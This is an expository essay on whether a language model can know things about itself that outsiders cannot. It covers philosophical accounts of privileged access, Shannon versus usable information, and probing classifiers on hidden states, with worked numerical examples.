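# Privileged self-access as a gap in usable information

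## What would it mean for a model to know something about itself that no one else can?

A language model is a computer program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models, and people often ask these assistants questions about themselves, such as how sure they are of an answer. Privileged self-access is the idea that a model's replies to such questions, or the computation behind them, can contain information about the model that no outside observer could get. The idea comes from philosophy, where it is a claim about people, and much of what makes it hard to state for a machine also makes it hard to state for a person.

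### Privileged access in people

You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself open the fridge, but everyone else has to rely on outward signs, such as your face, what you tell them or a blood test. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) uses this example to explain privileged self-access to people who study language models. *Introspection* (Sackur, 2026) distinguishes introspection, the ability to access one's own mental life, from interoception, which concerns the state of the body, and hunger involves both. The example applies to your judgement that you feel hungry, since a doctor may know better than you do whether your body needs food.

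Philosophers call your advantage in knowing your own mind privileged access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) splits it into two claims: that knowledge of your own mind is especially secure, and that you sometimes get it by a method no one else can use. Either claim can be true without the other. You might have a private method that works badly, or you might judge your moods better than anyone else does only because you have more of the same sort of evidence. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle took roughly this last view in 1949, suggesting that self-knowledge differs from knowledge of others at most in degree, because each of us is always around to observe our own behaviour.

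*Varieties of Privileged Access* (Alston, 1971) showed that philosophers had been treating very different ideas of "especially secure" self-knowledge as one. On each of these ideas, a person has some advantage over everyone else with respect to statements about their own current mental states. Alston defined the advantages using the textbook analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. You are infallible about your mind if believing something about it guarantees that your belief is justified and true. You are omniscient about it if the truth of a statement about it guarantees that you believe the statement with justification. Weaker advantages include incorrigibility, where no one else could ever show that you are wrong, and self-warrant, where your belief is automatically justified but may still be false. Alston then varied the strength of the guarantee, from logical necessity down to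 "usually", and arrived at 34 versions.

The strongest versions are hard to defend. Alston's counterexample is an overprotective mother who keeps her daughter from going out because she fears a rival, but who sincerely says that she only wants to protect the girl from harm. She has a desire she doesn't know about and credits herself with a motive she lacks, or at least has less of than she supposes, so she is neither omniscient nor infallible about her own mind. Alston thought self-warrant the most defensible version, but the weakest version matters most for machines. It holds that people's reports of their own current mental states are in fact more reliable than other people's estimates of them. Alston mentions it as what a defender would be left with after giving up the stronger versions. It compares two measurable success rates, without appealing to logic or special justification.

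Psychologists have compared people's explanations of their own choices with the guesses of outside observers. In studies that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers explained why they had picked one of several identical pairs of stockings. Position on display apparently drove the choice, but shoppers cited quality and denied that position had mattered, even when the experimenters suggested it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) reports that in such cases people's accounts of what had influenced them closely matched what outside observers guessed, so having made the choice seemed to give them no advantage in explaining it. Wilson later narrowed the conclusion, granting that people do have privileged access to the causes of responses that the conscious self produces.

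The design compares a subject's report with an outsider's guess about the same question to see which is closer to the truth. With people this often fails because there is no established answer to compare them with. A brain scan can identify pain only because someone first matched scans to what people said they felt, so the scan can't serve as a fully independent check on what they say. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the problem of calibration. The problem doesn't arise for many facts about a language model, and understanding why requires a rough idea of what happens inside the model.

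### How a language model turns text into text

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. At every layer, and for every token position, the model computes a new list of numbers called a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next like this, leaving out some rescaling:

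$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ is the one that leaves it. The attention term mostly brings in information from other positions in the text. The last term is a small network that transforms the information already at a position. Its input is $h'_\ell$, the state after attention's output has been added. Since each layer only adds to what it receives, the hidden state at any depth is the original input plus everything the layers so far have added.

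The attention modules and small networks contain billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use, while the hidden states change with the input. One run from the input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with the input "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three words. The scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car". The program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts another forward pass to get the next word.

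Sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides all the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In the toy case, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.50 at 2. The program can also skip sampling and always take the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

A model can be right about itself without having privileged access. Temperature, for example, is a setting of the model's own system, but the program applies it after the hidden states are computed, and later forward passes receive only the words that came out. Any evidence the model has about its temperature is therefore in the text, and a different model could work out the temperature from that text just as well. This is consistent with the experiments that Aoki and colleagues review, in which a model that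 had just written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reported a high temperature, and one that had written a "factual" sentence generally reported a low one, largely regardless of the real setting.

In the main round of training, developers adjust a model's weights so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round that starts from those weights and uses chosen examples of some task. Researchers who study self-knowledge can fine-tune a model to answer questions about itself, and they can fine-tune a second model to answer the same questions about the first.

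### Three facts about a model

The first example is whether the model's next answer will be correct. Suppose someone is about to ask it for the capital of Australia. An outsider can judge how hard the question is and may have a record of how the model did on similar ones, which is often enough for a decent forecast. But the outsider can't tell from the text whether the model, having read the question, is retrieving a well-learned fact or producing something that merely sounds right. The hidden states might hold some trace of the difference, but they can't settle whether the answer is correct. Whether "Canberra" is correct depends on Australia as well as on the model, and a model that learned a falsehood thoroughly may show no internal sign of the error.

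The second is what the model would say to a hypothetical prompt. For example, if someone asked it to name a river, would the name begin with a letter from the first half of the alphabet? An outsider who can run the model can find out by asking it, and one try is enough if the output isn't random. An outsider who has only old transcripts must extrapolate from them. Any advantage the model has therefore depends on the outsider being unable, or not allowed, to run the prompt.

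The third is what a given hidden state represents. For example, the hidden state at the word "bank" might represent a financial institution or the side of a river. Someone who sees only the text can guess which from context, but never sees the state. Having the weights lets a person read every number in the state, but the numbers have no labels. Barez and colleagues use a demanding standard for a right answer. They count a pattern in the hidden states as a feature for a concept if it predicts that the concept is present and if changing the pattern changes the related behaviour. Researchers have also fine-tuned models to describe hidden states in words. These models usually work better when they start as a copy of the model under study than when they start as a different model, which may mean that a model has an advantage in describing its own states. But Barez and colleagues also cite work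 showing that standard tests of such descriptions can be solved without access to the hidden states.

Only this last fact is the kind philosophers had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes introspection as concerning states that are going on now or have only just passed. That excludes the correctness of a coming answer and the reply to a prompt nobody has sent. Researchers who speak of privileged access in models have stretched the term to cover predictions about what the model will do or would do.

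The "no one else" part of the idea is also hard to apply to models. The philosopher David Armstrong thought of introspection as a kind of self-scanning, and accepted that in principle a scanner could be connected to someone else's mind. This isn't yet possible with people, but it is routine with language models, since anyone who has the weights can run the model and record every hidden state it computes. Taken literally, "no one else can know this" is therefore usually false of a model. It might still be true that outsiders do worse given the evidence they have and the effort they can put in, which is similar to the weakest of Alston's claims. How strong that claim is depends on who counts as an outsider, and researchers disagree about this.

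### Scoring a prediction

Measuring how much worse requires a way to score predictions. The usual score is the log loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability a person gave to what actually happened. It is measured in bits, and lower is better. Suppose a weighted coin lands heads 90% of the time, and three people each give a probability of heads before every toss. The first always says 50% and loses exactly 1 bit on every toss. The second always says 90% and loses 0.15 bits on heads and 3.32 bits on tails, for an average of 0.47. The third is overconfident and always says 99%, losing almost nothing on heads but 6.64 bits on tails, for an average of 0.68.

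No fixed forecast does better in the long run than the honest 90%. The loss that remains even then is the entropy of the coin:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The entropy is 0.47 bits for this coin and 1 bit for a fair coin. Entropy measures how unpredictable the coin is, while log loss measures how poorly a particular forecaster predicts it. Knowing that the coin is weighted reduces log loss by 0.53 bits per toss, which is the difference between the first two people. Language models are also trained to reduce log loss. If the next word after "The dog chased" turns out to be "ball", the toy model above, which gave that word a probability of 0.242, has a log loss of about 2.05 bits.

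Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and an outsider who knows only that rate predicts whether each answer will be right. The outsider's average loss is 0.47 bits per question, as with the coin. If a second predictor reads the model's hidden states and reduces the loss to 0.30 bits, the difference of 0.17 bits is a candidate measure of the information the model has and the outsider lacks.

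The 0.17-bit gap is only a candidate for privileged self-access. An outsider who looked at the questions themselves might predict well enough to close it. A better method of reading hidden states might widen it, so the measure has to be one of usable information, which counts only what a predictor of limited power can extract. Ryle would also point out that a gap can come simply from having more evidence. Still, two research groups could check and argue about a figure of 0.17 bits, which they could not do with the claim that "only the model knows". The question is whether we can replace that claim by defining privileged self-access as a measurable difference between two predictors of the same fact, one working from what the model has and the other from what an outsider has.

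## What is usable information, and why is Shannon information not enough?

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, already has a measure for differences like the 0.17-bit gap. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the entropy of $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

$H(Y\mid X)$ is the average entropy left in $Y$ once you know $X$. Let $Y$ be a fact about a model, called the target model, and let $X$ be that model's hidden states. An observer is any person, program or other model that tries to learn $Y$ from outside. For every observer who has the prompt and the weights, $X$ adds zero bits to what they already have, so counting these bits fails as a measure of privileged self-access.

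### Why the Shannon gap vanishes

A forward pass is a fixed calculation. If $s$ is the prompt and $\theta$ the weights, the hidden state is $h = F_\theta(s)$ for some function $F$. Someone who has $s$ and $\theta$ could compute $h$, so being told $h$ can't change any probability they ought to give:

$$I(h;Y\mid s,\theta) = H(Y\mid s,\theta) - H(Y\mid s,\theta,h) = 0$$

This is true for every $Y$, including whether the model's next answer is correct. The observer may still be unsure about that, but learning the hidden state would not reduce the uncertainty. Under Shannon's measure, the observer already has all the information that could be worked out from the prompt and the weights, however long that would take.

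Shannon information also doesn't distinguish one layer of a model from another. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, note that a layer's output can't contain more Shannon information about a task than its input. They expect some information to be lost between layers, because many neural networks contain layers that can't be run backwards. Standard language models usually lose none. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts produce different final hidden states for all but a vanishingly rare set of weights, and that ordinary training doesn't move a model into that set. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that shared a state. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states at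 one layer by trying tokens at each position until the computed state matches the observed one.

The proof treats weights as exact real numbers, but computers always round, so the search for collisions is better evidence about models in use than the theorem is. Nikolaou and colleagues list quantization, which rounds more coarsely, as a possible exception. If the result holds, a given model's hidden state has exactly as much Shannon information about any $Y$ as the prompt has. For example, a hard puzzle and a hidden state that encodes its solution would have the same amount of Shannon information about the answer.

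A Shannon gap does remain when the observer lacks relevant information. Suppose a company has two versions of a model. One would name the Nile when asked for a river, and the other would name the Thames. The company tosses a fair coin to decide which to deploy and doesn't reveal the result. An observer who sees only the prompt lacks 1 bit of information about the answer, which the model's hidden state could supply. Instructions in the prompt that the observer can't see would have a similar effect.

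Random draws can also leave a gap. If a model samples private notes word by word before it answers, its later hidden states depend on words the observer hasn't seen. The model still has no advantage in predicting future draws, because the program makes them after it has computed the hidden states.

Even this gap is smaller than it looks. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that programs sample with pseudorandom generators, which compute a long, random-looking sequence from a short starting number called a seed. A generator with a 64-bit seed contributes at most 64 bits of entropy, even if the model samples a million words. For an observer who also has the seed, the gap disappears.

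All of these are advantages of the kind Ryle described. They come from gaps in evidence and disappear once the observer has the missing evidence. A more interesting possibility is that an observer has all the relevant evidence and still does worse, because extracting the answer takes too much work. Shannon's measure doesn't account for that difficulty.

### Limiting the predictor

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them. But an analyst who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set of predictors in advance and measure how well the best of them can predict.

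They call this set a predictive family and write it $\mathcal{V}$. Each member $f$ takes a piece of evidence $x$, or the symbol $\varnothing$ for no evidence, and returns a probability for each possible value of $Y$. The family represents the observer's limits. It could be all linear models, all networks of a certain size, or all programs that finish within a second.

The family must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. For every forecast $P$ that some member can produce, the family must contain a member that gives $P$ whatever the evidence is, including when there is none. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated fair coins, and the only permitted predictor of $Y$ gives a 50% chance of heads without evidence, but 90% when $X$ is heads and 10% when $X$ is tails. Its average loss is 1 bit without $X$ and 1.74 bits with it, so $X$ would carry minus 0.74 bits of usable information about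 $Y$. Optional ignorance requires the family to include a predictor that always gives 50%, which raises the usable information to zero, the correct value for unrelated coins.

The next step is to define entropy relative to the family. The $\mathcal{V}$-entropy of $Y$ is the lowest expected log loss that members of $\mathcal{V}$ can reach, with or without the evidence:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right]$$

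The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over cases, and "inf" means the lowest value that members of the family reach or can get as close to as you like. Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)}_{\text{lowest loss without } X} - \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)}_{\text{lowest loss with } X}$$

The earlier 0.17-bit gap, between losses of 0.47 and 0.30 bits, is usable information in this sense if no member of $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve a loss below 0.30 bits by reading the hidden states. A different family could give a different figure for the same hidden states.

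Shannon's measure is the special case where $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor. For a given $x$, a forecast's expected loss is the true entropy of $Y$ plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the forecast matches the true probabilities and positive otherwise. In the earlier coin example, the forecaster who says 99% when the truth is 90% has a penalty of 0.21 bits. An unrestricted family includes the predictor that gives the true probabilities for every $x$, so the penalty disappears, the $\mathcal{V}$-entropies become ordinary entropies, and their difference becomes $I(X;Y)$.

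### Which of Shannon's rules still hold

Usable information is never negative. Optional ignorance guarantees that some allowed predictor ignores $X$ and makes the same forecast as the best predictor without evidence, so the best predictor with $X$ can't do worse than the best one without it. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, usable information is zero, as is Shannon information.

Usable information can't exceed Shannon information if the family $\mathcal{V}$ includes a forecast that matches the true overall frequencies of $Y$. For a yes-or-no fact, it is enough that $\mathcal{V}$ contains every constant probability. People often leave out this condition, but without it usable information can exceed Shannon information. Xu and colleagues show that for linear regression with fixed-width bell-curve forecasts, usable information equals $R^2$, the fraction of variance explained, times the variance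 of $Y$. If $Y$ has a variance of 100 and $X$ explains half of it, the usable information is 50 nats, or about 72 bits. When both variables follow bell curves, the Shannon information is half a bit. Usable information is larger here because the fixed-width forecasts are so poor without $X$.

Shannon information is symmetric, so $X$ has as much information about $Y$ as $Y$ has about $X$, but usable information can be asymmetric. Cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which cryptographers believe no fast algorithm can reverse. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains all reasonably fast predictors and $Y$ is a one-way function of $X$, then $X$ has a lot of usable information about $Y$, but $Y$ has very little about $X$. Finzi and colleagues, who note that Xu and colleagues state this without proof, prove a version of it for a closely related measure, assuming that suitable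 one-way functions exist. They also trained language models on rule 30, a simple update rule for a row of on-off cells that is widely thought to be one-way. The models' loss fell to the Shannon limit when they predicted the row eight updates after a given starting row, but stayed above the limit when they predicted the starting row from the later one.

The most important difference concerns processing. Shannon's data processing inequality states that no computation on $X$ can increase its mutual information with $Y$. It makes good sense for a telephone line, which can't deliver more than the caller put in. But it also implies that decrypting a message tells you nothing new. Let $X$ be an encrypted message, $t$ the decryption procedure, and $\mathcal{V}$ a set of ordinary text classifiers that have to predict something about the message's content. Then, as Xu and colleagues write it:

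$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X)\to Y) > I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) \approx 0$$

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) calls this result a violation of the inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is none, because processing only makes existing information more usable. They don't disagree about the mathematics. Shannon's inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, and the corresponding statement about usable information is false.

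A hidden state is also the result of processing a prompt, so it can hold usable information that the prompt doesn't, even though the Shannon gap is zero. Xu and colleagues tested a similar case with short videos of two drifting digits. When the digits moved by fixed rules, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so it couldn't be used to put shuffled frames in order. They could still recover the order from usable information, with an image-predicting network as the family, when the frames were fewer than nine steps apart.

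### A worked example: exclusive or

Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and let $Y$ be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. As *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) sets out, $A$ and $B$ together give the full bit of Shannon information about $Y$, while either one alone gives none.

Now suppose the observer can only use linear predictors. It computes a score $z = w_A A + w_B B + c$, with any numbers it likes for $w_A$, $w_B$ and $c$, and converts this into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$ that $Y$ is 1. There are four equally likely cases:

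| $A$ | $B$ | $Y$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $c$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $c + w_A$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $c + w_B$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $c + w_A + w_B$ |

To predict well, the observer needs high scores in the two middle rows and low scores in the top and bottom rows. But the middle scores add up to $2c + w_A + w_B$, and so do the other two, so it can't raise one pair without raising the other. Log loss also punishes a confident mistake by more than it rewards an equally confident success. If $\ell(z) = \log_2(1+e^z)$, which curves upwards, then the average loss satisfies

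$$\tfrac14\left[\ell(z_{00}) + \ell(-z_{10}) + \ell(-z_{01}) + \ell(z_{11})\right] \;\ge\; \ell\!\left(\tfrac14\left[z_{00} - z_{10} - z_{01} + z_{11}\right]\right) = \ell(0) = 1$$

The loss without any evidence is also 1 bit, so $A$ and $B$ hold exactly 0 usable bits for this observer.

Suppose the same observer also receives a third number $C$, the XOR of $A$ and $B$, computed at an earlier stage. The score $20C - 10$ brings the loss below 0.0001 bits, and steeper scores bring it arbitrarily close to zero. The evidence now holds 1 usable bit, although $C$ is a function of numbers the observer already had.

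An observer with a slightly richer family doesn't need $C$. A small network can have one unit that switches on when at least one of $A$ and $B$ is 1, and another that switches on when both are. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives XOR, so for a family that includes this network, $A$ and $B$ alone provide the full bit of usable information. Whether an observer "has" the information therefore depends on the computations it can do as well as those already done for it.

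The example also shows that accuracy can mislead. The linear observer can reach 75% accuracy by guessing 1 whenever either toss is 1, which is right in three of the four cases. It still has no usable information, because its confident error in the fourth case cancels what it gains on the others. Calling a family "linear" also doesn't fully specify it. If the observer could apply the same threshold and then choose any probability for each side, it would give 1 a probability of two thirds when either toss is 1 and zero otherwise, and would have 0.31 usable bits.

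This ambiguity comes up with real models. The comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* discuss linear predictors that read XORs from the hidden states of LLaMA-2-13B. One commenter tried a similar test on another model and got over 90% accuracy on two separate features but no more than 75% on their XOR. As someone noted in a comment about a third model, predicting "yes" whenever at least one feature is present gets about 75%.

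### Estimating it from data

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a real model, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Researchers have a sample of $N$ cases and find the predictors in $\mathcal{V}$ that do best on it. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting estimate $\hat I_{\mathcal{V}}$ can be from the truth. If the logarithm of every probability the family gives lies between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$

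$$\left|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat I_{\mathcal{V}}\right| \;\le\; 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit pure noise in a sample of size $N$. A family that can fit anything will fit chance patterns in the sample, so its estimate needs more data to be reliable. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so four times as much data halves the possible error.

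The bound guarantees that a large enough sample will probably give nearly the right answer for the chosen family and the population that the sample came from, but the guarantee is loose. Suppose no predictor ever gives the true outcome a probability below 1 in 32, which makes $B$ equal to 5 bits, and we want 95% confidence. With 10,000 cases, the last term alone is 0.27 bits, more than the whole 0.17-bit gap. Reducing that term to 0.17 bits takes about 25,000 cases. The bound covers the worst case, and actual errors are usually much smaller, but a researcher who reports a small gap should not rely on the theorem to support it.

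The theorem also assumes that the best predictor for the sample has been found, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) acknowledges isn't guaranteed with a large neural network. If training stops at a mediocre predictor, the measured loss with evidence is too high, so the estimate of usable information tends to be too low. Shannon information is still harder to estimate from data with many dimensions. One popular estimator can't exceed the logarithm of its batch size, so with 1,024 examples per batch it reports at most 10 bits, however much information there is.

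Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate usable information by fine-tuning two copies of a model to predict $Y$, one given the evidence and the other given an empty string. The estimate is the difference between their average losses on cases not used in training. New cases are needed because a network can become overconfident about its training examples. In their experiments, ten rounds of training on a language task sharply reduced the estimated usable information, while accuracy had barely started to fall.

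### Single cases

Usable information is an average, but someone may want to know whether the evidence helped with one particular answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues define pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information for this purpose:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

Here $g$ is the best predictor without evidence and $g'$ is the best one with it. The formula gives the number of bits by which the evidence reduced the loss on this case, and averaging it over all cases gives $I_{\mathcal{V}}$.

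If the model that is right 90% of the time gets a question wrong, the predictor with no evidence gave that error a probability of 10%. If a predictor that reads the hidden states gave it 40%, the pointwise value is 2 bits. If the model gets another question right, but something in the hidden states lowered the predictor's probability of a right answer from 90% to 60%, the value is about minus 0.58 bits. Single cases can be negative even though the average can't, because the predictor that is best overall will still do worse than the base rate on some questions.

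Very negative scores can point to mistakes in the data. On a test of whether English sentences are grammatical, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring examples had the wrong label. The scores are fairly stable across models on some tasks. Correlations between different models' scores were above 0.8 on a test of logical inference, but only 0.4 to 0.65 on the grammar test.

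The same case can have a different pointwise value in a different population. Averaging the values over a subgroup, such as all the history questions, doesn't give the usable information for that subgroup, because the predictors were trained on the whole population. Predictors trained only on history questions might do better.

### How researchers use the measure now

Work from 2026 applies the framework mainly to comparisons. Almudévar and Ortega use it to test whether two networks represent the same things. They find that two sets of hidden states can appear different under a restricted family of predictors but identical under a more flexible one. Their method relies on conditional usable information, which is the usable information that evidence adds to a stated baseline. *Conditional probing* (2021) developed this measure to study hidden states. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses a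 simple linear version to test whether text improves forecasts from past data, by subtracting the $R^2$ without the text from the $R^2$ with it.

Frey and Ethayarajh studied over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, and measured how much usable information the text held about whether an AI shopping agent would select the product. After ChatGPT's release, this amount rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest increase possible. A study with human readers found little or no change in how informative the listings were to people. The same text can thus become more informative for one observer but not for another, and the difference can be measured in bits.

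However, the number of bits of usable information depends on the evidence and the family, and doesn't describe how any particular system behaves. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) constructs two systems that each have 1 bit of usable information for the same family, but one makes no errors in use and the other is wrong half the time. Even if a model's hidden states hold a bit about its next answer, the model may not use that bit when someone asks what it will answer.

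Low usable information for one family of models is also weak evidence that it is low for others. Xu and colleagues examined methods meant to remove a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from a dataset's learned features by training the features against a network that learns to recover the attribute. On three datasets, the features hid the attribute from the kind of network used in training, but other kinds could still extract it.

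Finzi and colleagues make a more basic criticism. A family can limit how long a predictor runs, but it doesn't count the time spent finding that predictor. Any fixed encryption key, for example, has a fast program that decrypts every message because the key is written into it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains all fast programs, it includes this one, so the encrypted messages count as fully usable even though nobody could find the program without the key. Xu and colleagues avoid this by choosing a family of text classifiers. Finzi and colleagues prefer a single limit on the total time spent finding and running the predictor.

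The same loophole applies to language models. A large enough family includes a predictor that contains a copy of the target model's weights and can compute every hidden state from the prompt. For an observer with that family, the hidden states add no usable information beyond the prompt, just as they add no Shannon information.

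## What does a probe on hidden states measure?

In practice, researchers measure usable information with a probe, a small predictor trained to read a property from hidden states, rather than with a family of predictors large enough to contain a copy of the target model. A high probe score shows that the property is predictable from the hidden states. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about what else it shows, and in particular about whether the score is due to the model or to the probe.

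### From labels to a score

The 2021 survey *Probing Classifiers* traces the method to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers to predict grammatical properties from the lists of numbers that represented single words. Others soon probed the hidden states of translation systems to find out how much these systems, which had no built-in grammar, had learned from examples.

Much of the later debate was about parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, started with sentences in which every word already had one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They ran the sentences through ELMo, a language model from 2018, and recorded the hidden state at each word. ELMo's weights stayed fixed throughout. They then trained a probe on about 40,000 sentences to predict each word's tag from its hidden state alone, and scored it on sentences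 it hadn't seen. Their simplest probe was linear:

$$p(\text{tag}\mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The matrix $A$ and the numbers $b$ turn the hidden state $h$ into 45 scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to minimize the log loss. The trained probe tagged 97.2% of the new words correctly.

A linear probe's average log loss on new sentences estimates the $\mathcal{V}$-entropy of the tags given the hidden states, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the family of linear probes. Most of the early papers reported accuracy instead.

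ELMo may have computed the grammar of each sentence, so the probe only has to read off the result. But most words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe could also do well by identifying the word from the hidden state and giving it the tag it had in training.

### Has the probe just learned the task?

Hewitt and Liang tested the duller explanation with what they called control tasks. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help in predicting random tags, so a probe can only do well by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones:

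| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is slightly more accurate than the linear probe, but it can also memorise almost any tags it is given. Its score on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo.

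The two main layers of ELMo also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), and earlier researchers had found similar differences. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Perhaps the first layer doesn't represent parts of speech any better, and only makes words easier to identify. Hewitt and Liang suggested thinking of probes less as thermometers than as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

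Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean only that we can't tell what the probe relied on. It doesn't show that the property is missing from the hidden states. A high score on random tags can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although another check had ranked it the most selective. The method assumes that hidden states can't help with a random task, so a high score must come from the probe alone. But hidden states that clearly identify each word make random tags easier to memorise.

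Researchers still use control tasks, and they now design them around the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they were detecting more than position.

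### Is a stronger probe always better?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They argued that the natural goal of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the hidden states $R$ and the property $T$. For any probe $q$ that predicts $T$ from $R$:

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(T\mid R)\right]$$

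The last term is the probe's expected log loss. This loss can't be lower than the true uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known, so every probe underestimates the information in $R$, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate. On this view, the probe's size doesn't matter. Pimentel and colleagues also defended memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising a great many words. A lookup table is the ideal probe for Hewitt and Liang's random tags, so selecting probes for their selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising.

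But the same view makes probing look pointless, because the hidden states contain no more Shannon information about grammar than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues proved that the two amounts are equal for BERT, another early language model, assuming that no two of its hidden states are identical. They concluded that a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about BERT.

Their experiments used imperfect probes to compare BERT's hidden states with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. For English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits without evidence, 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT did slightly worse than fastText, including by 0.13 bits in Turkish.

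A negative result should be impossible under the mutual-information view, because BERT's state also determines which word it belongs to. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the negative result to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. They ended by urging researchers to define "ease of extraction" properly. They claimed that nobody had tried to, but noted that Xu and colleagues' usable information might be an exception.

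### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how easily labels can be extracted from hidden states by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they already shared a trained probe, each label would take about as many bits as the probe's log loss on it. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to get the probe to him.

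Their online code covers that cost indirectly. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags uncompressed. She and Bob each train the same probe on these, and she uses it to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger batches until Bob has all the tags. The total length is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\ell_j$$

where $K$ is the number of possible tags, $n_1$ is the number of tags in the first batch, and $S$ is the number of batches. Each $\ell_j$ is the total log loss on batch $j$ of a probe trained on all the earlier batches. A pattern that a probe can learn from a few examples makes the message short. A pattern that takes most of the data to learn makes it long, even if the final probe is excellent.

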